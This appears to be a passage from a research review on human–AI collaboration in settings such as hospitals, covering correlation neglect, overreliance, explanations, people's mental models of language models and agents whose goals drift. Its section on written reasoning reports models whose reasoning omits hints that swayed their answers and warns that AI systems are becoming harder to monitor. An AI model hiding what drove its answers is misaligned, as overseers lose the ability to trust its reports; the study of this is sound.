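Staff can also misjudge how much an AI's advice adds to what they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it from separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

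If the AI has only looked at the same X-ray as the doctor, and so always agrees, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. But a doctor who mistakes the flag for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%. Researchers call this error "correlation neglect".

Amin and colleagues work out when it makes an AI harmful. In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. Let *b* be the amount of information that everyone has beforehand, *h* the amount the person adds and *a* the amount the AI adds (technically, each is the inverse of a variance). Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

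- person alone: 1 ÷ (*b* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (*b* + *a*)
- person with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1 ÷ *T* + 2λ*a* ÷ *T*², where *T* = *b* + *h* + *a*

The first part of the last formula is the error the person would make if all the AI's information were new, and the second part is the extra error caused by the overlap. The table gives the errors when *b* and *h* are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's information.

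| Who decides | Weak AI (*a* = 0.3) | AI as good as the person (*a* = 1) | Strong AI (*a* = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.769 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.510 | 0.481 | 0.456 |
| Person with AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.491 | 0.455 | 0.415 |

The weak AI makes the person's judgement slightly worse, even though a third of the AI's information is new to them. The strong AI improves the person's judgement, but they would do better to let the AI decide. A person who allows for the overlap in information does better with every AI in the table than either the person or that AI does alone. In the model, a weak AI can worsen the person's judgement in this way only when the person already has more than half of the AI's information.

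Besides the error boundary, an operator's mental model needs to include which evidence the system used and whether the operator has already taken it into account. A nurse who is worried about a patient's fast breathing may feel more certain when the early-warning tool gives an alert. But if the tool reacted to the same breathing rate, the nurse has learned very little from the alert.

The MIT group extended the model in November 2026 to include how much people trust the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate, because the repeated evidence then seems stronger. It also shows that trusting the AI too little can partly cancel this error. The level of trust that gives the best decisions may therefore be lower than the AI deserves, which complicates the idea of appropriate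 trust. But low trust helps by offsetting another mistake, so it would start to do harm if training taught staff to allow for the overlap.

The researchers applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering test questions with a chatbot. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Correcting their trust would have added about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and almost none with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Both models are now old, and answering test questions is very different from hospital work.

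Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also did not allow for the overlap between the two, an error called correlation neglect.

### Judging the case first

If an AI's prediction influences how people read a case, an obvious remedy is to have them read the case before they see the prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways to make people think harder. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if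 they asked.

Together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and these may be the staff who need it most.

Showing the advice only on request may be the weakest of the three. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's answer would be wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties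 for wrong ones helped, but people with AI still admitted ignorance far less often than people without it. Professional accountability works partly through similar incentives, so it probably won't solve the problem alone either.

Asking staff to judge a case before they see the AI's advice may have another drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In signal detection terms, they became more sceptical of the AI's advice without clearly becoming better at telling good advice from bad. Recording a reading first did not slow them down, but a study of 19 people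 is too small to be conclusive.

The remedy also doesn't suit every kind of advice, because an early-warning tool can't wait for the nurse's opinion before it sounds an alert. But it could hide the routine scores until the nurse has rated each patient at the start of a round. That would cover the more dangerous case, in which the nurse doesn't check a patient because the score is reassuring.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

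Explanations may still be useful despite the failures in the nurse study and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. One response is that people engage with an explanation when it is worth the effort, and many explanations are not worth it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's advice much easier to check than the task is to do. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Solving a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its proposed route on the screen, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. This kind of explanation reduced overreliance on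 hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could check the route. Explanations that took more effort to read reduced overreliance less, and larger rewards for a correct answer made people rely less on wrong advice.

Time pressure limits how staff can check AI advice. Suppose a nurse has 20 seconds for each patient. The nurse won't read the whole chart, which takes a minute, but could do a ten-second check. That check helps only if it would reveal the mistake. Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve joint decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer.

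The annotations in the nurse study fail this test because highlighted readings don't show whether the prediction follows from them. The message "This score uses readings from midnight" passes, but only for one type of error. No short message can pass for omissions, because the nurse would have to check everything the AI might have missed. Explanations of this kind therefore work best when the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a drug interaction the nurse can look up, and less well for judging whether a patient is quietly deteriorating.

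Training can make checking more likely. Gonzalez and colleagues report that teams of clinicians and AI can outperform either alone when the clinicians have learned to question the AI and the system supplies evidence for its answers. Clinicians then have a reason to check the answers and evidence to check them against.

### Dividing the cases instead

Some economists doubt that giving skilled staff AI advice is worthwhile. Agarwal and his colleagues concluded from the radiologists' errors that a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond that of dividing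 the cases this way.

This prevents overreliance in the cases that people never see, but it also means they can't catch mistakes there. As with learning to defer, the AI can't account for what only a nurse would notice, such as a patient who has turned grey since the last readings.

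## Can people form accurate mental models of language models and AI agents?

An early-warning tool does one job, so a nurse can learn roughly where it fails. A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, and within a few minutes it might summarise a patient's notes, check a drug dose and draft a letter to the family. People quickly form expectations of it, but experiments suggest that they generalise too freely from what they have seen it do, and that its wording misleads them. AI agents, which use language models to carry out long series of actions, add another difficulty because the goals can change before the agent finishes.

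### Uneven skill

Someone who can do advanced calculus can nearly always do simple calculus, but success on a hard task is often a poor guide to whether a language model can do an easier one. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one question and then a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Gans argues that such a system's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether people can work out where it is reliable. The causes of this unevenness are also unclear. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large system, or whether the system carries them out. Developers may therefore be unable to tell users where the system is likely to fail.

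Without a better guide, people seem to reason about an AI system as if it were a person. That would explain why participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly et al., 2023) kept expecting an AI that was good at one task to be good at others. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and on average their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A nurse who sees a language model explain a rare drug interaction might likewise trust it to add up the doses, because any pharmacist who could explain the interaction could also do the addition.

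### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Online respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 types of task that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

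Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would. It predicted that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

People sometimes revised their expectations in ways that were reasonable but mistaken. After seeing the model Llama-2 correctly keep track of football players who swap positions, they became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. Llama-2 also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

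Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can lead to more mistakes. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. After seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can also do the simpler types and gives it all 300 questions. It gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong.

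To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their performance. For each question, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the probability people assign to its being right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. The researchers then divide the average by the highest score possible for that model. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is above α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

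| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (its largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for users who need 50% or 90% confidence and the worst for those who need 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

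That conclusion seems too strong. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so it can be converted into people's average confidence in the model on those questions. That average was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 pairs of questions. The score also ignores how many mistakes each model makes. If GPT-4 were wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and Alpaca on 600, and people relied on each in proportion to their confidence, they would accept about 124 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 366 from Alpaca. The results better support the narrower finding that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of a much weaker model.

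The estimates of people's confidence also came from the trained predictor, and they apply to someone who has seen a single answer, while regular users see thousands. But current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so their users have fewer failures to learn from, and an update can change which questions a model still gets wrong.

### What readers infer from the wording

Users who can't predict which questions a language model will get wrong might still recognise a wrong answer when they read it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested this with 301 people. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option, which users normally don't see. The researchers recorded this probability and then had the model explain its answer. Participants read the question and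 the explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. For short trivia questions, the researchers instead used the probability the model gave to its own answer being true.

The next table shows how well the hidden probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

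| Model and questions | Model's hidden probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

This corresponds to a sensitivity (*d*′) of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers were also too confident on the multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

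In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem because, as Steyvers and colleagues note, developers often train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

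The obvious fix is to make the wording match the hidden probability. To estimate the effect, the researchers reanalyzed the second experiment using only the responses whose wording happened to match. Readers' estimates for these responses were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched the probability. Readers' own answers to the questions also didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

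No one seems to have directly repeated Vafa's survey or this experiment with current models, but several 2026 studies suggest that the repair depends on a signal that is often weak. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated but poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. To get its error rate down to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers, and it would answer fewer than 400 of 1,000 questions.

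The confidence a model states in words can be even less informative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when they had supplied it than when the user had, largely regardless of whether it was right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether the answer was right.

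### Is written reasoning an accurate account?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The text reads like a colleague thinking aloud, so it is natural to treat it as a record of how the system reached its answer. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

To test whether a model's account of its answer is faithful, researchers often add a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor prefers option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed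 the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning.

A model's reasoning is valuable to operators, but they often can't see all of it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models left it out by default.

A model that reliably acknowledges one kind of hint may also fail to acknowledge another. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Having a model check the reasoning separately only partly solves the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its own solutions in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but it also flagged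 40 of the other 56. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the visible text is becoming a less complete record of how AI systems reach their answers.

Readers can also misunderstand reasoning text that is faithful. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and had the models regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the removed one had influenced it. The researchers then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

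In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and it depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model went on to something else. Another earlier sentence, which restated the problem and included the 60 metres, looks like the source, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the question. The test therefore shows that people can't tell what leads a model from one sentence to the next, but not that they misjudge why it reached its final answer, which is what an operator usually needs to know.

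### Does reading the reasoning help people judge the answer?

Even an unfaithful account could be useful if it helped people spot wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

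| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw a two-sided explanation. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, people who saw the full reasoning improved only by accepting more right answers, as with the fuller display in the experiment on uncrewed vehicles. Only the two-sided explanation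 noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, which matters more in high-stakes work. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a six-point difference could be chance, but two-sided explanations are easy enough to provide that they deserve a larger test with trained staff.

The evidence is less encouraging when operators know something the system doesn't, as they usually do. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The increase is modest, but it is in the wrong direction. A nurse who can see that a patient has turned grey, for example, needs to give less weight to an AI summary of the midnight readings, even if it is well argued.

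### Agents that work for hours with several people

In these experiments, one person judged one answer at a time. An agent, however, may work overnight on a task that several people have shaped, and their intentions may have changed by morning.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a paper from Microsoft Research, describe a cycle of four stages, "build, act, drift and rebuild". A hypothetical hospital agent that schedules operations shows how it works:

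- Build: surgeons and managers agree to fill every free bed with the patients who have waited longest for a hip replacement, and write this in a shared file.
- Act: the agent reads the file and begins to draw up next week's list.
- Drift: flu admissions rise, and at an afternoon meeting the staff decide to keep four beds empty. Nobody edits the file.
- Rebuild: somebody notices the difference, and the staff settle what the goal is now before the agent contacts any patients.

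The file has not changed since the morning, and the agent has interpreted its words correctly. But the staff no longer agree to the instruction, and nothing in the file shows that. Lindley and colleagues call this kind of status a "coordination property". Examples are whether a goal is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or superseded it, and whether everyone accepts it. People may differ on these points, as when a surgeon who missed the meeting still considers the old goal current.

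This problem is like that of the early-warning score that uses midnight readings, but it is harder to fix. A nurse can judge whether a breathing rate is still reliable partly by its age. Age is a much weaker guide to whether a goal still applies, since a rule written last year may still hold while one written this morning has lapsed.

### Three teams at work

Lindley and colleagues draw on three cases from 2026. In one, a small scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared store that its agents could read. It also used "question loops", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time before any analysis began. Three members gave three different answers to one question and had not realised that they disagreed. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements was never recorded in the store, so a colleague who took over the work could see what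 an agent had produced but not why.

In the second case, a machine-learning team relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted it differently. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

The third case is the researchers' own team, which tried to record nearly everything in a form that agents could use. Its goal files still went out of date because new ideas emerged in meetings and while people worked. The team also stored transcripts of those meetings, but there were 186 of them, and the agents read the goal files first. More documentation may not solve this problem. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and didn't generally make them more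 successful.

These cases illustrate the framework but do not test it, as Lindley and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the teams were small groups that volunteered to be interviewed and observed, and the third studied itself. Nobody compared how often misunderstandings arose with and without agents, or tested whether rebuilding at the right moment prevented errors. All three teams did office-based research, where a misunderstanding wastes time but seldom injures anyone.

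### Checking common ground and choosing when to stop

People prevent a good deal of drift with short questions and confirmations, such as "Do you mean the Tuesday list?" or "Right, four beds", which researchers call grounding acts. Lindley and colleagues report a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models produced fewer of these acts than people did across several sets of dialogues, and seemed to respond as if both sides already understood each other. Newer models may do better, but a fluent reply with no question in it is still poor evidence that the agent and the operator mean the same thing. The scientific team's question loops suggest that designers can build some of these acts into agents.

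An agent that asked before every step would defeat the purpose of using one. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Lindley and colleagues, identify four forms of oversight in software development: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring the agent live, and reviewing its work afterwards. Each falls short in the hospital example. Limits and a joint plan would have reflected the morning's goal. A person watching live would have seen the agent follow the file exactly, and a review the next day would have come after the agent had phoned the patients.

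Lindley and colleagues would therefore concentrate checks at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Here, that means checking before the agent tells forty patients to come in, rather than when it draws up the list, which is easy to redo. The agent may not be able to detect that a goal has lapsed, since the evidence may be in a conversation it has no record of. But a designer can require it to stop before messaging any patient, show the goal it is using, and ask whether that goal still holds, even when nobody has noticed the drift.

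### What carries over from older guidance

Much of the older guidance still applies and only needs to be extended. Operators still need agents to be observable, predictable and directable, but they now also need to see the goals and files an agent is acting on. They also still need to know who is responsible for checking what. In the scientific team, one analysis could need checks by several specialists, and the code an agent handed over rarely showed which specialists were needed.

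Guidance that relies on a system's account of itself needs new tests for language models. The SAT model calls for showing an agent's reasoning, and in the experiments behind it, the display showed factors that had gone into the recommendation. A language model's reasoning text, however, may omit what decided the answer. Klein and colleagues' rule that a machine should signal when it is about to fail has the same weakness if the only signal is the model's stated confidence. Until such signals have passed tests on the task in question, sources and raw data that an operator can check are a safer basis for trust.

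Teaching operators the error boundary is also less certain to work, as the failed training on exam questions suggests. It may be more practical to limit what the model is used for. A hospital could approve a language model for a few tasks, measure its errors on each, and teach staff about those errors. The model would then be closer to the single-purpose tools studied in the older research. Staff would still need to avoid using it for similar tasks that the hospital hadn't approved.
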